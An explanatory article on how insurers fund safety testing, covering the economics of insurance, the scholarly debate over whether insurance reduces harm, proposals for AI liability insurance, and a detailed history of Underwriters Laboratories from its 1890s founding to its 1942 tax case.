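# Insurer-funded testing and certification, from Underwriters Laboratories to AI liability insurance

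## How insurance works and why insurers pay to find hazards

In insurer-funded testing, insurance companies use customers' premiums to pay for laboratory tests, inspections and safety research. The best-known example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety-testing organisation that fire insurers founded in the 1890s. Insurers have also sent engineers to inspect boilers, factories and nuclear power plants, and since 2024 a few have begun to apply standards and audits to artificial intelligence.

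Insurers have a commercial motive to find hazards. They promise to pay for certain losses, so they keep the money when those losses don't happen. Legal scholars and economists disagree about whether this motive is strong enough to reduce harm overall.

### Premiums, limits and pooling

An insurance policy is a contract in which a customer, the policyholder, pays a premium and the insurer pays for certain losses if they happen. Property insurance covers damage to the policyholder's own buildings and goods. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes other people for harming them. Most policies have a policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, and losses above it fall on the policyholder, the victims or the taxpayer. Many policies also have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. An exclusion is a clause that removes a whole kind of loss, such as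 war damage, from the policy.

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what conditions and at what price. It starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A factory with a 2% chance each year of a $10 million fire has an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The insurer must charge more than that to cover staff, claims handling, profit and the cost of holding enough capital to pay claims. The owner may still be glad to pay $250,000, because the business can survive a predictable yearly bill more easily than an uninsured $10 million fire.

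Large companies could often absorb the loss from a fire themselves, but they buy insurance anyway. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) attributes this partly to the services that come with a policy, such as safety advice and claims handling. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. The company did not fund the paper, and he finished the research before he joined.

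An insurer can carry risks that would ruin one owner because it carries many of them. If it covers 1,000 such factories, it should expect about 20 fires a year, and between 16 and 24 in roughly two years out of three. That range holds only if the fires are independent. If all the factories use the same faulty valve, it can cause losses under many policies at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. Insurers protect themselves against bad years by buying reinsurance, which is insurance on part of their own losses, and by holding capital. European rules require them to hold enough to get through a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. Capital is expensive, so insurers gain from steadier losses as well as smaller ones.

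Those gains go to the insurer's owners, who are shareholders in a stock insurer and policyholders in a mutual insurer. Money that a mutual saves on fires therefore belongs to the factory owners it insures.

Insurance also weakens people's incentive to be careful, because someone else will pay for the loss, an effect called moral hazard. Insurers try to reduce it, and losses generally, through loss control, which consists of inspections, engineering advice and safeguards that they require as a condition of the policy.

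AI companies and their customers are now looking for this kind of protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human direction) and the businesses that use them both need insurance, because an agent can wreck its owner's data or harm a customer who then sues.

### What an inspection is worth, and what a laboratory test is worth

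Suppose an engineer's inspection of the factory costs $40,000. After the owner repairs the faults the engineer finds, the yearly chance of the $10 million fire drops from 2% to 1%, and the expected loss drops from $200,000 to $100,000. If the policy limit covers the whole fire, an insurer that pays for the inspection saves $100,000 in expected claims, for a net gain of $60,000.

When removing a hazard reduces claims, the insurer keeps the saving because it has already fixed the year's premium. Legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make this point in a summary of their work published by the Cato Institute. They add that competition gives insurers a second reason to look for hazards. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs the customer, and take business from its rivals.

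Competition can also make an insurer lose money on an inspection. Suppose the inspection cost $150,000 and kept the chance of fire at 1% for five years. The insurer would save $500,000, but only if the customer stayed all five years. A rival that had spent nothing on the inspection could offer the safer factory a lower premium at the first renewal. If the customer switched, the original insurer would have spent $150,000 to save $100,000. Trout reports that Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers do much to make the world safer, raise this objection.

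The difficulty is worse with a laboratory test, because the result helps every insurer. Suppose a $50,000 test shows that a common type of wiring overheats, builders stop using it, and fire insurers together save $1 million. An insurer with 2% of the market saves $20,000, so it loses $30,000 if it pays for the test alone. It would need 5% of the market to break even. If fifty insurers of that size split the bill, each would pay $1,000 and save $20,000. But each would do slightly better by letting the other forty-nine pay, because it is hard to keep news about bad wiring from a company that did not contribute.

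Insurers have sometimes avoided this problem by setting up joint bodies, though Trout calls such cooperation the exception. American car insurers fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. According to Trout, the insurers that fund it hold 80% of the market, so companies that do not pay get very little of the benefit.

Still, insurers are better placed than their customers to pay for shared benefits. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing the neighbours' cars, but the buyer cannot charge the neighbours for this. An insurer of many local cars gains part of that benefit, and insurers often take 20% off the premium of an owner who fits the device. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, applies the same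 reasoning to a fire-resistant house, which protects the houses around it. As in the laboratory example, the argument depends on market share, because an insurer that covers 2% of the houses on a street has hardly more reason than the homeowner to pay to protect the others.

### Paying for a test, controlling it and losing by it

When people call a test independent, they often don't say whether they mean who pays for it, who controls the tester, or who loses money if the result is wrong.

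A manufacturer pays for a certificate to help sell its product, so it wants a quick, cheap pass, and a laboratory that depends on such fees has some reason to keep manufacturers happy. An insurer that pays for the same test can also use a fail, because it can then refuse to cover the product, charge more or ask for changes. But insurers have customers to please too. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that many insurers offering cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar events, still rely on questionnaires because they fear that better methods would upset clients.

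Control of a testing laboratory means the power to write the standard, choose the engineers and decide what to publish. A manufacturer with that power can leave out a hazard it already suspects. An insurer in control will look hard for hazards that produce claims but may neglect others. For example, a fire insurer has no financial reason to ask whether a heater gives off poisonous gas if its policies pay only for fires. Insurers can have this control even when manufacturers pay the laboratory's bills.

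A safety test can wrongly pass a dangerous product or wrongly fail a safe one, and the two mistakes cause different losses. When a dangerous product passes, the insurer pays claims up to the policy limit. The manufacturer may also lose money through lawsuits and lost sales, but it cannot pay out more than it owns. A company whose assets would not cover the harm it might cause is "judgment-proof", and has too little reason to avoid that harm. When a safe product fails, the manufacturer loses sales and buyers go without something useful, while the insurer loses little more than a premium. An insurer therefore has good reason to avoid false passes and only weak reason to avoid false fails, while a manufacturer has more reason to avoid false fails.

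Trout considers insurers credible judges of safety because their own money depends on being right. This is true only of hazards they cover, since an insurer loses no money by misjudging a hazard it has excluded.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argued that insurance can reduce carelessness, though economists have usually treated it as a cause. The paper compared insurers with the public bodies that otherwise police safety. Government agencies inspect only a small sample of what they regulate and are not paid by results. Courts see only the evidence that the two sides bring. Insurers hold data on large numbers of similar accidents and lose money when they misread it.

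Insurers can also adjust premiums to reflect a precaution, whereas a regulator would have to require it or leave it alone. If sprinklers cut the expected loss by $5,000 a year, the insurer can take up to $5,000 off the premium and let each owner decide whether to fit them. Ben-Shahar and Logue contrast two insurers that might pay for the same ladder injury. A health insurer does not know which ladder its customer bought, but the ladder maker's liability insurer asks how the company designs, builds and inspects its ladders. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers' incentives do not always match society's.

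Abraham and Schwarcz published the main reply in 2022. The sceptics' central objection is that insurance makes people less careful, and that much of insurers' safety work only repairs damage that insurance itself has done.

Suppose the factory's owner, without insurance, would have kept the yearly chance of fire at 1.5%. With insurance, the owner takes less care and the chance rises to 2%. An inspection that lowers it to 1.8% saves the insurer $20,000 a year, and the insurer can fairly call this loss control, but the factory is still more likely to burn than if nobody had insured it. Compared with having no insurance, harm falls only if the inspection brings the chance below 1.5%. Settling the argument over whether insurers reduce harm therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without them, which a list of their activities can't provide.

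Good comparisons are scarce, and their results differ. Trout cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and one by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman on drivers who let insurers monitor them in the hope of a discount. In the second study, safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but those who volunteered also became 30% safer once monitoring began. Pollution insurance seems to reduce harm from rare disasters such as oil spills, but its effect on small, frequent leaks is weak or even harmful.

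The optimists often cite workplace accidents. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for injuries to their workers, and Trout credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with part of the 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But machinery and working methods also changed in those years, so we cannot tell from the fall alone how much of it insurers caused. Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on narrower evidence that workplaces, especially at larger firms, became safer when insurers tied each employer's premium to its own accident record.

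Another weakness of liability insurance is that the insurer pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible, so it can save money by helping the policyholder escape blame instead of preventing the accident. Research by Shauhin Talesh, which Trout cites, found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff expect something similar with AI. Where insurers have little data and no agreed list of effective safeguards, they may bring in lawyers and demand symbolic measures that leave the systems as dangerous as before.

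Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer, but that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in preserving risk, because without it they would have nothing to sell. The strong form of this claim is hard to reconcile with the car insurers' campaign for compulsory airbags. Insurers that compete on price also find it difficult to act together on such an interest, for the same reason they find it difficult to share the cost of a test.

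### Trout's model of when it works

Trout accepts that both sides have real examples and asks what separates them. He begins with an imaginary world without insurance, where everyone is rational and well informed and the courts make companies pay in full for the harm they do. Each company there spends on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Insurance could not improve on that level of spending and could only add moral hazard.

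Real companies depart from this ideal because of what Trout calls distortions. The larger these distortions are, the more good insurers can do. He says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when it prevents more harm than it causes through moral hazard.

A judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay for all the harm it might cause, has too little reason to prevent that harm. Suppose a firm has $1 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 million of damage to its neighbours. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm can lose no more than $1 million, so its expected loss is only $10,000. It will turn down a $40,000 safeguard that would remove the danger. An insurer responsible for the full $10 million would charge more than $100,000 a year and drop nearly all of that if the firm installed the safeguard, so the firm would save money by installing it. But the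 firm has no reason to buy such a policy unless the law requires it, which is why arguments about judgment-proof companies tend to end in proposals for compulsory insurance.

Trout describes further distortions that affect rich companies too. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can copy the results. One company's accident can ruin a whole industry's reputation, but each company would rather let the others pay for prevention. Governments tend to rescue important industries and compensate victims after a disaster, which reduces what the company responsible has to pay. People also tend to treat very small chances as zero, and a manager who expects to stay for three years gains little from preventing an accident that might happen in thirty years. An insurance premium makes the company pay for that risk every year.

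He sees a smaller role for insurers where the victims are a company's own customers, because customers who can see that a product is dangerous will buy a different one. He sees the largest role in rare, very large accidents that injure outsiders, although losses from these accidents are also the most likely to exceed a policy limit.

Insurers then need the means to change behaviour. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort insurers' methods into seven categories, including risk-based pricing, loss prevention services, research and dealings with public regulators. Trout's list includes deductibles, monitoring, refusal to insure, safety codes and refusal to pay when a policyholder has broken the terms. Most of these methods depend on some kind of test, because an insurer can't reward care without detecting it. Deductibles are an exception, but Abraham and Schwarcz object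 that a deductible is simply an uninsured part of the loss. Trout partly agrees, but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size.

According to Trout, how much insurers achieve with these methods depends on four factors: the type of policyholder, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. He doesn't quantify them, so the scheme gives little help when they have opposing effects.

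Insurers focus most of their hazard-finding on large commercial policyholders. Sending an engineer to a refinery costs very little compared with the refinery's premium, while a visit to a house might cost more than the homeowner's annual premium. Companies also keep records that an insurer can check.

Insurers can most easily control risks where carelessness soon leads to a claim. With asbestos, by contrast, workers breathed it in during the 1950s and 1960s, and the major lawsuits came decades later, too late for premiums to change anyone's conduct. Risks that change quickly are also hard to control, because last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. When a risk is new, insurers like to sell small policies and use the claims to work out the price. They cannot do that with catastrophes, so they either model how the disaster would unfold or leave the market. People in the industry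 told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of attention. He judges that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought of, even very uncertain ones, but bad at pricing dangers nobody had imagined, as with terrorism before September 2001.

Trout finds that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals. A mutual's customers own it, so they keep the savings from prevention and have reason to watch one another. Some of this success may be due to who joins, since careful firms have the most to gain from insuring only with other careful firms. Specialised insurers, whether mutual or stock, also do well because they know the industry they cover, as even the sceptics accept.

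The larger an insurer's share of the market, the more it gains from paying for a safety test. An insurer with half the market would gain $500,000 from the $50,000 wiring test, so it would need no partners to fund it. Trout cites research on housing insurance in Switzerland in which insurers with a monopoly invested more in prevention. However, where the law makes companies liable only for negligence, courts in practice judge negligence against what the rest of the industry does. A monopoly insurer then has reason to bring its worst customers up to the usual standard, but much less reason to pay for research that would raise the standard, because every customer that fell short of the new one would become easier to sue.

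## How fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, 1893 to 1916

In the early 1890s American fire insurers found they were losing money on the buildings they thought safest. Respectable merchants owned many of these buildings, so arson seemed unlikely, and insurers suspected electricity. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916) tells the story from the files of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the national association of stock fire insurers. At one meeting a member complained of "mysterious causes at work, which we do not understand".

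The causes were ordinary. In a tailoring workshop, two electric irons left on set fire to the tables around midnight. Elsewhere, a lift motor threw sparks into sawdust put under it to soak up oil. But insurers couldn't charge more for dangerous wiring, or refuse to insure it, until they could tell it from safe wiring, and the equipment was too new for their claims records to help.

In August 1892 electrical inspectors from many local insurers' associations met at the National Board's rooms, and the meeting led to a code of rules for installing wiring. An electrician could learn from such a code how to run a wire, but somebody had to test a particular company's switch to find out whether it would overheat.

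### Merrill and the World's Fair

William Merrill, a young electrical engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to do this testing. As an inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, a local association of insurers, he urged the board to start testing equipment before manufacturers sold it. The board turned him down. Brearley (1923), in *A Symbol of Safety*, says only that the insurers did not feel justified in authorising a laboratory. They may have had a sensible reason, since Boston would have paid for results that saved money for insurers nationwide.

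Merrill got his chance in Chicago, which was preparing for the World's Columbian Exposition of 1893. Miles of electrical wire ran beneath the fair's plaster buildings. In the Palace of Electricity, builders had put untried connections close to walls of jute and plaster. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, the fair's insurers considered refusing cover in 1892. That threat led Daniel Burnham, who ran construction, to strengthen the fair's fire brigade and water supply and to accept stricter inspections than he had planned.

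Two organisations of Chicago insurers then asked their Boston colleagues for an expert, and Merrill came. He followed the fire patrols around the site and examined the wiring, the exhibits and the alarm system. The insurers wrote the policies, at least partly because of his inspections.

The fair still had fires. In the summer of 1893, twelve firemen died at the Cold Storage Building, most of them in falls when a smokestack collapsed. Investigators blamed the smokestack's design, which an electrical inspector had no particular reason to check. A year later, after the fair had closed, fire swept through the empty buildings.

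### The first tests

Manufacturers and contractors who had met Merrill at the fair began asking him how to confirm that their equipment was safe. In 1894, with money from stock fire insurers and some of the equipment makers, he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau in a room on the third floor of a fire patrol station, above the horses. The room held a bench, a table, some measuring instruments and a few chairs, which Brearley values at about $350 in total. Merrill had one helper and a clerk.

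Merrill signed the first official test report on 24 March 1894. The product was an asbestos paper sold as "Noncombustible Insulation", whose maker said that it would neither burn nor absorb water. Merrill found that it was fireproof, but that it absorbed water and could not count as an electrical insulator.

Asbestos resisted fire, which was the property fire insurers cared about most. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work and that of other fire-prevention experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The company argues that the material saved many lives from fire, but asbestos fibres also killed people who inhaled them, a harm that fire policies did not cover.

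In 1895 the bureau completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. By then the National Board had begun to contribute, and the bureau had taken the Board's name.

Merrill's work soon expanded from electricity to fire hazards in general. Chemists had found a cheap way to make acetylene, a gas that burns brightly, but the crude generators people used to produce it tended to explode. The Chicago insurers assigned their sprinkler inspector, William Robinson, to study the problem. Insurers in Boston and Atlanta were studying it too, and the three groups published conflicting reports. The National Board ended the conflict by moving all the testing to Chicago.

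Robinson and Merrill also tested automatic sprinklers. They expected the established engineers of the eastern states to attack their reports, so they sat up at night going over them page by page. Instead, Merrill recalled, manufacturers whose sprinklers they had criticised came to see them and began making the improvements. This is Merrill's own account, but it suggests that a critical report could lead a manufacturer to improve its product before any insurer adjusted premiums.

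In November 1901 he turned the bureau into a company, Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. (UL). Its Illinois charter allowed it to test appliances and contract with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers. In 1903 the National Board voted a larger sum, which paid for land and a fireproof building on East Ohio Street.

### How much the insurers paid

Merrill later wrote that he knew of no other business that had given "a quarter of a million dollars" to such a cause. He meant the insurers' total contributions, most of which probably went into buildings and equipment. In a 1912 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011), George Babb, then president of the National Board, said that the Board had paid for the buildings and plant and took neither rent nor dividends. Fees from manufacturers were meant to cover the running costs.

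Brearley puts UL's budget for a single year, around 1916, at $300,000, including work that manufacturers paid for. This figure is easy to confuse with Merrill's.

Brearley also wrote in 1916 that the National Board was UL's chief source of money and ran it "at a large annual deficit". Merrill disagreed. He complained about press notices in which the office of Wilbur Mallalieu, the Board's general manager, claimed that the Board made large yearly contributions. Those claims, he wrote, would "not bear analysis" beside UL's published accounts. Both Mallalieu and Merrill had a motive, since Mallalieu, who wrote the introduction to Brearley's book, wanted the public to credit insurers for their generosity, and Merrill wanted UL to look independent of them. Merrill's version is easier to believe because it fits what Babb had told the Board's own members in 1912.

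The insurers controlled the laboratory. Riegel (1916), in *Fire Underwriters' Associations in the United States*, reports that National Board members had bought all of its shares. A council of 22 experts, drawn from insurers' associations and the wider field of fire protection, had to approve every report before it went out. Schulte (2012), in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill explained that people with long experience of a device in use could best judge what a laboratory result meant. The director of the federal Bureau of Standards held one seat on the council. Manufacturers could attend the tests of their products.

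Merrill often said that the insurers had acted with "the public welfare chiefly in mind". Brearley, in a book copyrighted by UL, said that they had founded it for "purposes of pure self-interest". The United States Board of Tax Appeals came closer to Brearley's view in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942). It refused to treat UL as a charity for tax purposes, partly because some of UL's earnings had benefited private shareholders and individuals.

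### From a test report to a premium

When a product received a favourable report, UL sent subscribers a card describing it, and the National Board included it in its published lists of approved appliances. Neither UL nor the National Board had power over premiums, which local associations such as the New York Fire Insurance Exchange set.

Riegel, who was writing a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how these associations worked. An inspector visited a building, mapped it and noted how a fire might start or spread there. Clerks then calculated the premium from a rating schedule, a long table of charges for dangerous features and deductions for safe ones. A short schedule used in New England had 17 items, while the Universal Mercantile Schedule, on which New York based its own, had 3,400.

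Suppose a schedule set a shop's base rate at $1.00 per $100 of insurance, added 20 cents for an open lift shaft and subtracted 30 cents for sprinklers. The owner would pay 90 cents per $100, or $450 a year for $50,000 of cover. Enclosing the shaft would cut this to $350. An inspector could see that the shop had sprinklers, but not whether they would open in a fire. UL could test this, and the inspector could then check its list for the make.

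The association sent the finished rate to its members on a card. In a large city each member might receive 50,000 cards a year. When an insurer sold a policy, it often had to send a copy to a "stamping department", where clerks checked that the insurer had charged the official rate.

Owners responded to these prices. Willis Robb, who managed the New York exchange, said that architects commonly submitted their plans before building to find out the rate. Riegel thought that a higher premium on a bad building did more good than "a vast amount of education".

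But Riegel estimated that in the territory of a large exchange, the schedules didn't apply to five-sixths of the 300,000 or so buildings. These buildings paid a minimum rate, which was the same for every building of a general type, such as dwellings. A family that bought approved wiring for an ordinary house paid the same rate as a neighbour who hadn't. For most buildings, a UL test could therefore affect safety only by means other than insurance rates, such as the builder's choice of materials or city regulations. By April 1901, 125 municipal governments were enforcing the National Board's electrical code.

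The discounts were also largely guesswork. When Missouri's insurance department investigated, a man who had set fire rates for almost the whole state testified that he had no figures on losses for different kinds of building. He admitted that his rates "might be termed guesses". Another expert, who wrote rating schedules, had never seen statistics on buildings with sprinklers. Insurers could learn from UL that a sprinkler worked, but they did not know how much money it saved them.

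### Why rival insurers shared the cost

The National Board charged its members in proportion to their premiums, so the companies that stood to save the most from tests also paid the most for them. This reduced the temptation to let others pay. Nearly all the large stock insurers belonged, about 160 companies by 1916, so few big competitors could benefit without contributing. The main outsiders were the mutual insurers.

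The Board's assessment was also so small that a company would hardly have resigned to avoid it. In 1915 it was one-seventeenth of 1% of premiums, so an insurer that collected $1 million paid about $590. That covered the Board's city inspections and building code as well as its support for UL.

Fire insurers had further reasons to cooperate that a modern insurer might not have. They often divided a large building among four or five companies, so a fire started by one bad switch could cost several competitors money. They had also learned that working separately was expensive. Riegel imagined a district with 40,000 commercial buildings, each insured by two companies. If every company sent its own inspector at $5 a visit, the inspections would cost $400,000. Sharing one inspection per building would reduce that to $200,000.

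Duplicated laboratory testing caused worse problems than wasted effort. Insurers did not know which of the conflicting acetylene reports from Chicago, Boston and Atlanta to believe, and a manufacturer could presumably have quoted whichever suited him.

The insurers paid jointly for tests for about twenty years before they agreed to pool their claims records. Until then, each company treated its figures on which kinds of building were profitable to insure as a trade secret.

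### Did joint testing depend on joint prices?

The companies that paid for UL also fixed premiums together through their local associations. Trout and colleagues, in their plan for insuring AI agents, cite the founding of UL as proof that insurers can coordinate. If the fire insurers could coordinate only because they had agreed not to compete on price, UL is a weaker precedent for anyone who wants to copy it.

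There is a good argument that they did need the agreement. When every company charges the official rate, no rival can undercut an insurer that has spent money on safety. Riegel wrote similarly of building inspections that the money spent on rating a building "would be wasted" if competition then forced an insurer to charge less. The history also supports this argument, since Merrill's bureau began under the Chicago insurers' association and the Western Union, a regional body of insurers (unconnected with the telegraph company) that supervised rates across the Midwest.

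The National Board's history is a problem for this argument. Insurers created the Board in 1866 to agree on rates and commissions, but it gave up setting rates in 1878, long before it paid for any of Merrill's tests. Without that power it nearly collapsed, and in the late 1880s it had only about 25 members. It then took up fire prevention and lobbied against hostile state laws, and by 1901 it had 129 members.

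The timing of the Board's spending is also evidence against a close link, because the Board raised money for testing when it could not fix prices. Around 1899 a price war in New York cost the insurers millions of dollars in premiums. That December the Board nevertheless approved a plan for a national body of engineers to test appliances. In 1900 some members tried to restore the Board's control of rates but failed because too few companies would sign. Merrill incorporated UL in 1901, and the Board gave it the money for a new building in 1903.

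State laws against insurers' agreements on rates can't settle whether joint testing needed joint prices, because the laws too rarely produced real price competition. If joint testing did need joint prices, one might expect support for UL to have weakened as these laws spread. Riegel lists 22 states that had them in 1912. Where a state banned rating associations, a supposedly independent expert would often calculate the rates and sell them to all the companies, which then charged them as before. When Missouri passed an especially strict law in 1913, the insurers stopped selling policies there until the state agreed not to enforce it.

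Insurers probably needed fixed prices to use the laboratory's results in premiums, but not to pay for the laboratory. At $590 for every $1 million of premiums, companies could compete fiercely and still pay for tests. Competition could undermine a rating schedule much more easily, because if one insurer charged extra for bad wiring and another ignored it, the owner would go to the second and leave the wiring alone. The habit of cooperating probably helped too, since the insurers had spent decades arguing about rates in the same committees before anyone asked them to pay for a laboratory.

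Keeping the two activities in separate organisations had a legal advantage. Riegel observed that lawmakers attacked the bodies that set rates but left alone those that only worked to prevent fires. The protection was not complete. In December 1911 a fire hose manufacturer sued the National Board, claiming that the Board was a monopoly that had damaged the company's business. Babb told members that it was the first lawsuit the Board had ever been involved in.

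### Did fires become less common?

American fire losses rose throughout UL's early years. They passed $153 million in 1899 and averaged about $250 million a year after 1905. Around 1910, someone at a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, which wrote safety standards and worked closely with UL, pointed out that losses were growing rapidly despite the association's work. According to Brearley, the members had until then been rather satisfied with what they had done.

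These totals don't show that UL failed, because the country had more buildings each year, and more property in them that could burn. A single disaster could also hide any improvement. The San Francisco fire of 1906 cost insurers about $220 million, far more than better switches could have saved in a year.

Merrill started with electrical fires, but the counts of them are too far apart to measure a trend. One insurance journal counted 121 in 1890, with losses of $1.2 million, and 750 in 1900, with losses of $6.4 million. The National Board's electrical bureau listed 2,650 for the year ending in April 1900, more than three times the journal's number. Even a reliable count would have to be compared with the number of buildings with electricity, which was growing quickly.

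The praise for UL is much stronger than the numbers justify. In a 2016 book that it authorised, UL credited itself with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths". Brearley's 1923 book, whose copyright UL owned, said that UL's engineers and inspectors saved thousands of lives a year. Supporting either claim would have required comparing fires in buildings with approved equipment to fires in similar buildings without it.

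About half of the products that manufacturers submitted around 1916 failed, which is better evidence that the tests were serious. However, a manufacturer whose product failed could still sell it to anyone who didn't ask for an approved one.

Some people at the time tried to count results. New York's fire commissioner predicted that the city would have 1,000 fewer fires in a year if his firemen inspected buildings. They made about 1.5 million inspections, and in 1915 the city had 1,002 fewer fires than the year before. One year's drop is weak evidence that the inspections prevented fires.

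The insurers were only beginning to collect the data they needed to do the same. In January 1915 the National Board opened an office to gather reports of every insured fire in the country, with its cause and the type of building, and it classified about 500,000 in the first year. It put off until 1916 recording how much insurance the companies had sold on each type of building. Until it had both sets of figures, it could count the factories that had burned but could not tell whether factories were burning more often than before.

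## How manufacturers came to pay for Underwriters Laboratories' tests

Fire insurers paid for UL's land, building and equipment, but they expected manufacturers to pay for the tests. By the late 1930s manufacturers were paying for almost everything UL did, while officers of fire insurance companies still ran it.

Manufacturers paid because some products were hard to sell without UL's approval. UL told them in a pamphlet that most American insurers, and many public officials, architects and building owners, accepted or required a UL listing. The United States Board of Tax Appeals, which examined UL's finances in 1942, noted that some manufacturers had their own laboratories. Those companies were paying for much of the testing twice to get UL's approval.

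### Fees, labels and factory inspections

A manufacturer began by sending UL a description of its device, and UL replied with the number and sizes of samples it wanted. Tests took between ten days and six months, and averaged about a month in 1916. UL told insurers and other subscribers which products passed. About half failed in that period, and UL reported those results only to the manufacturer.

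UL also refused to act as a consulting engineer for products that failed. The manufacturer could read the safety standard for its type of product, make its own changes and pay for another test. A small change was often enough to pass. The refusal was sensible because if UL had designed the repair, it would have been judging its own work.

The manufacturer owed UL the fee whether or not the product passed, so UL earned as much from a failed test as from a successful one. If UL had charged only for passes, it would have lost money on every failure.

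Besides charging test fees, UL sold manufacturers labels to put on their goods, so buyers could see the approval on the product itself. UL says it began this label service in 1906, because a manufacturer could switch to thinner wire, for example, after its sample had passed the laboratory test. An inspector checked the first batch of goods at the factory against a handbook and then returned regularly.

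The service grew from about fifty million labels a year in 1915 to about fifty million a month in 1923. By then UL's inspectors were visiting thousands of factories from offices in 68 cities.

Fees for labels and inspections gave UL a financial reason to pass products, even though the test fee was the same either way. Suppose a test cost $200, and labels and inspections for an approved product brought in $100 a year for ten years. UL would collect $1,200 from a product that passed and $200 from one that failed. But UL also had to consider that its labels would lose their value if insurers and city inspectors stopped trusting them.

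### The insurers stop paying but keep control

UL's authorised history dates its financial split from the National Board of Fire Underwriters to 1917, after which UL relied on manufacturers' fees. The split may have changed less than this suggests, because the Board's president had already told members in 1912 that fees were meant to cover the running costs.

The National Board and UL each wanted some distance from the other. C.F. Shallcross of the National Board worried that a manufacturer who lost a great deal of business because of a UL decision might sue the Board as well as the laboratory. In his letters to Merrill, he mentioned disputes over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill was more concerned about UL's reputation. Some outsiders thought that UL served the Board's interests, and Merrill disputed the Board's claims to be supporting it with large yearly payments.

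The insurers kept control of UL despite both men's worries. Until 1936 a few individuals held all of UL's shares in trust for the National Board. Alphonso Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired UL's board of directors from 1921 to 1938.

In 1936 UL became a non-profit corporation with no shares. In *Setting Safety Standards*, political scientist Cheit (1990) dates UL's legal independence from the insurance industry to this change. But the new corporation's rules left the insurers in charge, as a dispute over its taxes soon showed.

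### The tax case

UL claimed it owed no income tax for 1936 to 1938 because it was a charitable, scientific or educational organisation or, failing that, a business league (a trade body that does not seek profit). The law denied the exemption if any of UL's earnings benefited private shareholders or individuals. The Board of Tax Appeals therefore had to find out who paid UL, who ran it and who gained from its work.

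Manufacturers paid UL $1,820,186 in 1937, roughly 99% of its income. The rest, about $15,000, came from investments. UL had contracts with about 3,000 manufacturers, with more than 4,000 factories. It returned $80,834 to customers of the label service and still made a profit of $183,339.

Insurers paid no dues to UL. Its trustees could have charged them, and the National Board would have owed one share for each member company, but the trustees never needed the money. The insurers' main contribution was the about $300,000 that the Board had put into UL in its early years. By 1936 UL had net assets of about $950,000.

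Thirteen of UL's fifteen trustees were officers of stock fire insurers. The other two were UL's own president and the general manager of the National Board. UL's 17 voting members elected the trustees. One member, the National Board, had 198 votes, one for each company that belonged to it, and the other 16 had one vote each.

The tribunal ruled against UL in February 1942. It reasoned that fire insurers needed to know which products were dangerous and would have had to run tests themselves without UL. UL sent them its findings in cards, lists and bulletins. Because the manufacturers' fees covered the expense, the insurers were getting UL's "investigation and research without cost". They gained privately from UL's earnings even though UL never paid them a dividend.

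The tribunal also thought that manufacturers passed the fees on in their prices, so buyers of approved products ultimately paid for the tests. It treated UL's publicity as a form of selling. UL had made a 43-minute film about its Chicago laboratory and kept twenty copies circulating among clubs, fire chiefs and insurers. Such publicity taught people something about safety, but also to look for the label, which made the label worth more to manufacturers.

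One member, Murdock, dissented, and two others agreed with him. He argued that UL existed to protect the public and that any benefit to insurers was incidental. Insurers outside the National Board could get the same information as those inside it. He saw no evidence that UL had saved its members the cost of their own tests, or that approved products cost more. He also denied that UL worked for the manufacturers in any ordinary sense, because they could not choose the tests or decide what UL did with the results.

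Murdock had a fair point about the evidence, since the majority inferred that the insurers saved money from the fact that they had set UL up, and did not estimate how much. But he did not dispute who held the votes. His remark about outside insurers also helps explain why manufacturers' fees suited the industry so well. Because manufacturers paid, the National Board's members did not have to cover the share of outside companies that used UL's lists for free.

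UL appealed the decision of the United States Board of Tax Appeals, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 1943. The court agreed that the National Board tightly controlled UL, and it described UL's work as "science for the sake of business". It also pointed out that an ordinary buyer could not get UL to test anything. The ruling adds little new evidence, since the judges were deciding only whether the Board of Tax Appeals had enough evidence to support its findings. Congress later restored UL's tax exemption, according to Cheit.

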